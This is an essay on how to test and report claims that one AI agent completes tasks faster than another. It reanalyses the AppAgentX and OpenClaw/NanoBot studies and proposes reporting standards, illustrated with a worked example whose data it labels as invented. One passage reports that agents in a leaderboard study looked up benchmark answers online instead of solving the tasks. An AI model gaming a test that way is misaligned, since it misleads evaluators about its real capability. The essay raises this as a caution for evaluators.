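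If the observations were runs, the evidence would be weaker. Suppose each group had 5 tasks with 5 pairs of runs each. These 25 observations would fit all the published bounds. Suppose also that half the variance among the pairs came from differences between tasks. The variance of the mean would then be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as the t-test assumed. Dividing each t-value by √3 and comparing it with a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom would give p-values of about 0.06 for short tasks, 0.02 for medium and 0.008 for long. The agent would still look faster on medium and long tasks, but the evidence would no longer support the claim that it is faster in every group.

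The size of the benchmark gives some reason to worry about this. The AppAgent benchmark consists of 45 general tasks and 5 that its developers describe as long-duration. The long group had at least six observations, so if it contained only those five tasks, the observations must have been runs. (Some of the general tasks may also take more than ten steps, in which case there is no problem.)

The rule about solved tasks supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o without memory, which Jiang and colleagues label the baseline in their main comparison, solved 16.9% of the tasks, or about 8 out of 50. The three groups together need at least 20 observations. Eight tasks run five times would provide enough, but averaging each task's runs would leave only eight. Averages would be enough if the timing test used a stronger baseline or another benchmark, or if a task counted as solved after one success in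 five runs.

### Which claims the results support

If the observations are tasks, the results support the claim that AppAgentX was faster in every length group. All three p-values are well below 0.05, and the differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The tests were one-tailed, but doubling the p-values would still leave all of them below 0.02.

The results contradict the claim that the agent saves the same number of seconds at every task length. It saved 62.9 seconds more on long tasks than on short ones. The standard error of that difference is √(3.6² + 10.9²), or about 11.5 seconds, so the difference is about 5.5 standard errors from zero. Even with the smallest possible groups, its 95% interval runs from about 35 to 91 seconds.

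The percentage saving might still be the same in every group, but a reader can't check this from the table, which leaves out the baseline's average times. If the baseline averaged 30, 75 and 180 seconds, the agent saved about 41% or 42% in each group. If it averaged 30, 100 and 400 seconds, the saving fell from 41% on short tasks to 19% on long ones. A reader could estimate the averages from the paper's violin plot, which shows the spread of each agent's times in each group. But the plot doesn't show which times belong to the same task, so a reader can't tell whether the paired differences were skewed or whether one or two tasks produced most of the saving.

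"Stability" is therefore a fair description only in the sense that the new agent was faster in each group; the size of its advantage varied. The phrase "varying task difficulties" is also a little too broad. The groups differ in the number of steps, and all three exclude the tasks that at least one method failed, which are likely to be the hardest.

### The savings on whole benchmarks

The savings in the three groups are also hard to reconcile with other results in the same paper. Jiang and colleagues compared AppAgentX with AppAgent, an earlier phone agent, on two larger benchmarks. For the AppAgent benchmark, multiplying the average number of steps by the average time per step gives an estimate of the times.

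| Benchmark | Tasks | Comparison | Without AppAgentX's shortcuts | With them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent benchmark | 50 | Same agent, no shortcuts | about 209 s | about 91 s | about 118 s |
| DroidTask | 158 | AppAgent | 106 s | 56 s | 50 s |
| Mobile-Bench, single-app tasks | 332 | AppAgent | 150 s | 42 s | 108 s |

An average over three groups can't be larger than the largest of the three group averages, which is 75.3 seconds. The savings on the AppAgent benchmark and on Mobile-Bench are both well above that. The estimated saving on the AppAgent benchmark rises further, to about 190 seconds, if the baseline is GPT-4o without memory. The DroidTask saving could be an average of the three groups, but only if between 43% and 60% of the tasks took an expert more than ten steps.

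Several innocent explanations are possible. Tasks that every method solves tend to be easier and quicker, and comparing more methods would have left Jiang and colleagues with fewer such tasks. The step counts for the AppAgent benchmark may include failed runs, which take more steps, while the time comparisons exclude them. Multiplying two averages also gives only a rough estimate of the average time.

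The baseline may have been different too, and that could matter a great deal. The longer version of the paper gives average times per step for three agents with three underlying models:

| Underlying model | Mobile-Agent-v2 | AppAgent | AppAgentX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.6 s | 15.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Claude 3.5 | 38.4 s | 13.8 s | 11.4 s |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 s | 20.3 s | 17.5 s |

AppAgentX saves between 13 and 27 seconds per step compared with Mobile-Agent-v2, but less than 3 seconds compared with AppAgent. The early version of the paper had only the first comparison, so its readers would have got a much larger estimate of the time saved per step.

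The success rates also leave it unclear which runs went into each result. If Jiang and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times, they had 250 runs, and every success rate should be a multiple of 0.4%. Of the four rates they report for the AppAgent benchmark (16.9%, 69.7%, 70.8% and 71.4%), only 70.8% is. They may have calculated a rate for each app and averaged those, or lost some runs to technical faults. A reader can't tell which tasks, or which baseline, the savings of 12.4, 30.7 and 75.3 seconds describe, though none of this suggests that the t-tests are wrong.

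### Whether the shortcuts would help on new tasks

The times of an agent that learns from experience can depend on what it practised before the timing began. Jiang and colleagues describe no separate set of tasks for learning the shortcuts, so AppAgentX may have practised the timed tasks. If it did, its times show how fast it is on familiar routines. That is reasonable to measure, since the agent is meant to speed up routine work, but it isn't evidence of how fast the agent is on new tasks.

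If the agent kept its memory across the five repeats, its first run on a task would have been slow and the later ones fast. The reported average would then combine the run spent learning with the runs that benefited from it, so it would depend on the number of repeats. The time spent learning also matters to users. If learning a shortcut adds 200 seconds once and the shortcut saves 40 seconds each time, a user who does the task fewer than five times loses time overall.

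A later test of other agents' shortcuts gives some reason for caution. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 139 tasks in 11 Android apps. The researchers ran the same phone agent on half of the tasks with each of five sets of shortcuts. They had prepared one set themselves, and agents had generated the other four from their own runs.

| Shortcuts | Tasks solved | Shortcuts that worked | Mean time |
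|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | – | 189 s |
| Prepared by the researchers | 52% | 100% | 152 s |
| Generated: replay of a whole task | 34% | 10% | 245 s |
| Generated: replay of part of a task | 43% | 73% | 237 s |
| Generated: adapted to the current screen | 38% | 75% | 216 s |
| Generated by Mobile-Agent-E | 49% | 71% | 225 s |

Only the prepared shortcuts made the agent faster. The four generated sets made it between 14% and 29% slower, probably in part because the agent loses time both trying a shortcut that fails and recovering from the failure. Replays of whole tasks nearly always failed, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to small changes in the environment.

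The shortcuts that adapted to the current screen cut the agent's steps on the tasks it solved from 96% to 82% of the number a person needs. Its mean time across the test still rose by 27 seconds, so an evaluator who counted only steps would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

None of the four generated sets came from AppAgentX, which might well check more reliably whether a shortcut applies. The mean times also have no confidence intervals and appear to include failed runs. The experiment makes it harder to assume that learned shortcuts save time in general, but it doesn't refute Jiang and colleagues' result.

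The underlying model also matters. When Zhao and colleagues gave their prepared shortcuts to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, its mean time fell from 179 to 156 seconds. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B also averaged 179 seconds without shortcuts, but it averaged 188 with them and often called shortcuts it didn't need. Jiang and colleagues' table is useful evidence here because AppAgentX had the shortest time per step with all three underlying models. But time per step doesn't measure completion time, because it leaves out how many steps each agent took.

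### OpenClaw and NanoBot

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) compares two programs that turn a language model into a general assistant. OpenClaw is a large program with many services, and NanoBot is a much smaller one. Both ran on the same workstation and used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Their settings and search tools differed, so the comparison is between two complete systems and can't show which part of OpenClaw made it slow.

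On 100 prompts with one attempt each, OpenClaw fully completed 31 and NanoBot 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The timing results come from a separate record of 23 of those prompts (7 short, 8 medium and 8 long). Salman and colleagues didn't use the resource measurements from the full set, partly because ten records had a zero in every resource field. All ten were failures, and nine were OpenClaw's, so treating the zeros as real measurements would have made OpenClaw's resource use look lower than it was.

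OpenClaw took longer than NanoBot on 19 of the 23 prompts. Its median time was 34 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for NanoBot. The geometric mean of the ratio of OpenClaw's time to NanoBot's was 2.98, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 5.06. A two-sided sign test gave p = 0.0026.

A reader can check the p-value by hand. If each prompt were a fair coin toss, the chance of OpenClaw being faster on four or fewer of the 23 would be

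(1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855) / 2²³ = 0.0013,

and doubling it for two tails gives 0.0026.

The interval can also be used to estimate how much the ratio varied between prompts. On the log scale, the interval's half-width is about 0.52, which implies a standard error of about 0.27 and a standard deviation of about 1.3. Ratios within one standard deviation of the mean on that scale would run from about 0.8 to 11. NanoBot was clearly faster on average, but the average is a poor predictor of the ratio for any single prompt. The mean log ratio is about four standard errors from zero, so a paired t-test on log ratios would have led to the same conclusion as the sign test.

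### How much of the gap is faster failure

The time comparison includes 13 of the 23 prompts on which both systems failed. NanoBot was faster on ten of those 13, so part of its measured advantage comes from failing sooner.

The recorded times suggest that many runs ended early. Sixteen of the 23 prompts were medium or long. Salman and colleagues intended medium prompts to take minutes and long ones to involve many stages, yet three quarters of NanoBot's runs ended within about 17 seconds. Even if those included the runs on all seven short prompts, at least ten runs on medium or long prompts ended that quickly.

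But faster failure doesn't fully explain NanoBot's advantage. NanoBot was faster on 19 prompts in total, so it was faster on 9 of the 10 where at least one system made progress. A two-sided sign test gives p = 0.02 on those ten prompts and p = 0.09 on the 13 joint failures, so the direction of the difference is at least as consistent where at least one system made progress. The published summary gives only one overall ratio, so we can't tell whether NanoBot's advantage on these ten prompts was threefold or much smaller.

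If we apply Jiang and colleagues' rule and keep only the prompts that both systems fully completed, 5 of the 23 remain. NanoBot was faster on all five, but with so few pairs a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625. A one-sided test would give 0.031. The evidence that NanoBot finishes successful work sooner is therefore consistent but weak, and much weaker than the headline p-value of 0.0026 suggests.

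Salman and colleagues also counted how many prompts each system had completed within a given time, which combines speed and success without discarding any runs. After 10 seconds, NanoBot had fully completed three prompts and OpenClaw one. After 30 seconds, each had completed five. NanoBot finished its sixth within a minute, and OpenClaw needed longer. The two systems look closer by this measure than by a threefold ratio.

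Each system has only one recorded time per prompt. The confidence interval for the overall ratio already reflects some of the resulting noise, because each prompt's ratio includes the random variation in its two runs. But a reader can't tell whether a large ratio on one prompt would appear again in a second run, and the scores give reason to doubt it. The same 23 prompts also have scores from the 100-prompt benchmark, and the two sets of scores agree on only 15 prompts for OpenClaw and 13 for NanoBot. Salman and colleagues could not establish whether the differences came from new runs, changed conditions or rescoring.

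They also have no record of the time limit, or of whether the two systems ran one after the other, alternately or at the same time. Uneven server load alone is unlikely to have produced a threefold difference. The missing time limit is a bigger problem, because if some of OpenClaw's failures ended only when the time ran out, the ratio depends partly on that limit.

### Restraint about task length

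Salman and colleagues divided tasks into three groups by length and could have tested timing in each, but they published only the overall timing result. They did break down success rates by length, and they describe the pattern as an association because the groups also differ in subject, difficulty and the tools required.

Separate timing tests for each length would have been of little use to readers, because each group has only seven or eight prompts. In a group that small, a two-sided sign test is significant at the 0.05 level only if the same system is faster on every prompt. If OpenClaw were truly slower on 83% of prompts at every length, as it was overall, each group would have only a 22% to 26% chance of a significant result.

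The choice of prompts also limits the claim. Salman and colleagues chose the 23 prompts partly to expose differences in running time and memory use, and they restrict the timing result to this set. The threefold ratio may be larger than it would be on the other 77 prompts. Their interval shows how much the ratio would vary if they drew different prompts from a pool selected in the same way.

### What a reader can verify

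The two studies are strong in nearly opposite places.

| | AppAgentX | OpenClaw and NanoBot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | Not given; at least 6, 8 and 6 | 23 |
| Runs per task | 5 | 1 |
| Basis for the length groups | Steps in an expert's demonstration | Intended scale, from seconds to many stages |
| Average saving in each group | In seconds | Not given |
| Confidence interval | Recoverable from t | Given |
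| Failed runs | Excluded; number not given | Included; outcomes counted |

Jiang and colleagues collected better data for a timing comparison. They ran each task five times instead of once, and they grouped tasks by an expert's steps, which another researcher could reproduce more easily than groups based on intended scale. But a reader can only check that their statistics are consistent with one another. The reader would need the number of observations to calculate the exact p-values, and would need to know what counted as an observation to judge whether the test was appropriate.

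Salman and colleagues have weaker data, but a reader can recompute the p-value, estimate the spread, count the joint failures and see that only five prompts bear directly on the speed of successful work. They also disclose which records are missing, including the time limit and the run order, and that one person who knew which system was which scored every result. These disclosures let a reader judge the result much more accurately, although they make the study look less rigorous than one that omits such details.

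Salman and colleagues have promised to release their datasets and code after publication. If the release includes the time for every prompt, anyone could calculate the ratio for the five prompts that both systems completed. Jiang and colleagues promised to release AppAgentX's code, which would let others time the agent on new tasks but wouldn't show which tasks and runs produced the original three t-values.

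## Reporting the result

Jiang and colleagues could have settled most of the doubts about AppAgentX's speed by adding a few sentences and a file of task times. Omissions like these are common. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo cites a survey of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which included any statistical test. The share may be different among papers that introduce new agents.

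### What a reader needs

To check a claim that one agent is faster than another, a reader needs these details:

- The number of tasks in each length group, before and after exclusions. A large drop in the long group suggests that mainly the easier long tasks remain.
- The number of runs per agent on each task, and whether the evaluator used their mean or median.
- The unit of analysis, because counting runs as if they were tasks exaggerates the evidence.
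- How the evaluator measured task length and when they fixed the boundaries, so that a reader can rule out circular grouping and a search for the lowest p-value.
- The timing conditions, including hardware, dates, run order, time limit, built-in pauses, and the model's version and provider. A model's name isn't enough. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that services which pass requests on to several providers may use differently compressed versions of a model under one name.
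- The rule for failed runs, with the number of tasks that both agents, only one agent or neither solved.
- The direction of the test, the number of tails, and when the evaluator chose them.
- Exact p-values. A reader can't apply Holm's correction to "p < 0.05".
- The mean difference in seconds and the time ratio, each with a 95% interval, because a p-value gives the size of neither.
- The number of tests, including those on metrics, models and benchmarks that the write-up leaves out.
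- Both agents' times on every task. With these, a reader can recompute the results, try another test and see whether one task produced most of the saving.

The agents' logs are worth releasing too. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of their leaderboard runs with an AI model and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. In a timing comparison, such a run could be mistaken for a very fast success.

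### A model table and paragraph

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents on 60 tasks, 20 in each length group. All the results in this example are invented.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | under 5 min | 5 to under 20 min | 20 min or more |
| Tasks tested | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Solved by both agents | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Solved by the new agent only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Solved by the baseline only | 0 | 1 | 3 |
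| Solved by neither | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Baseline's mean time | 70 s | 240 s | 900 s |
| Mean difference (95% interval) | −11 s (−21 to −1) | −38 s (−74 to −2) | −120 s (−396 to +156) |
| Time ratio (95% interval) | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.93) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.86 (0.64 to 1.15) |
| One-tailed p, log ratios | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.13 |

The times, ratios and p-values cover only the tasks that both agents solved. A paragraph to go with the table could read:

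> Among tasks both agents solved, the new agent took about 18% less time than the baseline on short tasks and 16% less on medium ones. On long tasks our estimate is 14% less, but the 95% interval runs from 36% less to 15% more, so we can't tell whether the new agent is faster. We grouped the tasks by human time and fixed the boundaries before the first run. Each agent ran five times on each task, on the same machines and in random order, with a time limit of ten times the human time. We counted a task as solved only if all five runs succeeded, which left 41 of the 60 tasks. We analysed one log ratio per task. We planned three one-tailed t-tests for a speedup and ran no others. The short and medium results remain significant after Holm's correction. When we kept all 60 tasks and recorded failed runs at the time limit, the time ratios were 0.82, 0.86 and 0.94. All the tasks came from one benchmark,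 and both agents used the same underlying model. The supplementary file gives the time of every run.

Here is an overclaiming version of the same result:

> The new agent completes tasks in 16% less time than the baseline (p < 0.001). The improvement holds across task lengths, although it is slightly smaller on long tasks. The agent will save users time in their everyday work.

The 16% and its p-value are calculated correctly, but they come from a single unplanned test that pooled all 41 solved tasks. Of those, 33 were short or medium, so the pooled figure is weak evidence about long tasks. The first sentence also omits the 19 excluded tasks, which is why the model paragraph begins with "on tasks that both agents solved". The model paragraph also gives the size of each saving instead of using "significantly faster", which many readers take to mean "much faster".

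The second sentence makes two claims about long tasks, and the data support neither. "Robust across task lengths" would need a significant result in every group, and the long group has a p-value of 0.13. "Fades slightly" is based on the drop in the saving from 18% on short tasks to 14% on long ones. Dividing the time ratio for long tasks by the ratio for short ones gives 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.42, so the percentage saving could be considerably larger on long tasks or could disappear. The model paragraph therefore says that the evaluator can't tell whether the saving changes with task length.

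The last sentence generalizes from a benchmark to people's work, but users will also give the agent tasks that it fails, which the main analysis excluded. The model paragraph includes the source of the tasks and no prediction about other work.

### Which wording the evidence permits

The wordings in the next table run from modest to ambitious. The last column applies each to the invented result.

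| Wording | Evidence needed | Does the example support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Faster on these tasks" | Paired times under equal conditions, and a saving too large for run-to-run variation to explain | Yes, on average, for the 41 tasks both agents solved |
| "Faster on short and medium tasks" | A significant result in each named group after a correction for all the groups tested | Yes, for solvable tasks similar to those tested |
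| "Faster in each group tested" | A significant result in every group, with the groups fixed in advance | No, because p = 0.13 for long tasks |
| "Similar proportional saving across this range" | A 90% interval for the change in the time ratio that lies inside a margin chosen in advance | No, because the interval for long against short tasks reaches 1.34 and a reasonable margin is 1.25 |
| "Robust on new tasks" | A saving on fresh tasks, drawn from the work that the claim covers | No, because the evaluator tested no such tasks |

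It is better to name the tasks and groups in which the agent was faster than to write that the result "appears robust". That wording makes the same broad claim as "is robust" with less confidence, so it needs the same evidence.

The evidence needed to call an agent "robust on new tasks" depends on what the agent is for. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Agents That Matter* that many agent benchmarks hold back too few unseen tasks, or none, which lets developers build agents that do well only on the benchmark. They argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more different the unseen tasks have to be. A developer who sells an agent for one travel website could test it on new bookings there, but an agent meant to work on any website has to be tested on websites that its developers never used while building it.

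### What existing guidance leaves out

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Authors use the checklist to state whether the paper gives error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind its main claims. They should explain what kind of variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. They also state whether the claims match how far the results are likely to generalise, and how much computing the project used, including experiments left out of the paper.

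A timing study can satisfy the significance item and still be impossible to check. A significance test is enough for a "yes", so AppAgentX's three t-tests would qualify. The checklist doesn't cover the number of tasks left after exclusions, the unit of analysis, the number of tests or the direction of a one-tailed test. It covers running time only as the time needed to repeat the experiment. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* has items for the exact number of runs and the average runtime for each result, but two average runtimes don't show how the agents compared on each task.

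NeurIPS also accepts error bars of one standard error if the authors label them. Arawjo objects that readers treat such a bar as almost certain to cover the true value, when the chance is only about 68%. Arawjo found that most AI developers who show error bars use standard errors, often without a clear label, and recommends labelled 95% intervals instead.

In 2021, the checklist's only line on statistics asked whether authors had reported error bars, for instance across repeated runs. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" as the checklist grew, but considers the original question reasonable because error bars show whether a result is stable or varies wildly. Agents' completion times vary enough between runs that the question is worth asking of any timing comparison.

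Government guidance is newer. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agents, and invited comments until March 31. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, still cited that draft in July in its *Best Practice* (2026). That document leaves out agent evaluations and the interpretation of results, and refers evaluators of agents to the NIST draft, among other sources.

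The draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each test item alongside the averages, and to qualify their claims. It also separates variation between repeated attempts from variation between test items. All of this is useful for timing, but the draft concentrates on capability, where the obvious score for a failed run is zero. A failed run has no equally obvious completion time, so an evaluator who follows the draft still has to choose a rule for failures and report it.

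*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of researchers at Princeton University, criticises the draft for treating the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who ran every task five times in their own study of 14 models, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to publish how much the results on each task vary between runs, and to describe the worst outcomes as well as the average. The same advice makes sense for completion times. An agent that averages 100 seconds may take about 100 seconds every time, or it may take 60 seconds on four runs out of five and 260 on the fifth. The comment mentions the consistency of an agent's resource use, but it is mainly about reliability and doesn't explain how to compare two agents' times.

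*AI Agents That Matter* deals more directly with efficiency. Kapoor and colleagues ran several coding agents five times each on 164 problems and measured their accuracy, cost and running time. They included simple baselines, such as asking the same model again when its code failed the example tests. The best complex agent was not significantly more accurate than a baseline that retried with slightly more randomness each time, and one complex agent cost over 50 times as much as that baseline.

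A report on speed should include a simple baseline, because a complex new agent may be faster than a complex old one but slower than running their shared underlying model in a retry loop. It should also give the cost, because a developer can make an agent faster by paying to run several attempts at once and keeping the first that works. In their main results, Kapoor and colleagues weigh accuracy against cost in dollars. They suggest that the same approach could include delay, but an evaluator would still need to add the paired analysis and the length groups.

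### What full reporting costs

NeurIPS lets authors omit error bars if they explain that calculating them would take too much computation, a reason NeurIPS (2022) also gave as acceptable. This is sensible when each extra data point means training a large model again. It rarely applies to a timing comparison, because the evaluator already has a paired difference for every task. Even if each agent ran each task only once, the evaluator can compute a confidence interval from the variation among those differences without more runs.

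Most of the other details only add length to the report. The evaluator already knows the group sizes, exclusions, boundaries, time limit, tails and number of tests, and can put them in an appendix if space is short. The file of task times for the invented example needs only 60 rows. If the tasks have to stay private so that developers can't train models on them, the evaluator can replace the task descriptions with code numbers and still publish the agents' times, human times and outcomes.

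Repeated runs cost money, though often less than people might expect. Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. At that price, the 600 runs in the invented example would cost about $1,100, compared with $220 for one run per agent on each task. The cost per run varies widely, since input for the most expensive model on the leaderboard was priced at 150 times as much as input for the cheapest, and long tasks need more input.

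Adding more long tasks would be harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true saving of 14% on long tasks, the evaluator needs about 35 long tasks that both agents solve, if the log ratios vary as much as they did in the example. Both agents solved only 8 of the 20 long tasks, so the evaluator would have to test about 88 in total. The 680 extra runs would cost about $1,250 at the leaderboard's average price, but someone would also have to write and check 68 new tasks that each take a person at least 20 minutes.

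The International Network advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget when choosing how many tasks and runs to use. An evaluator who can't afford more long tasks can still publish the results for all three groups and claim a speedup only on the short and medium tasks.
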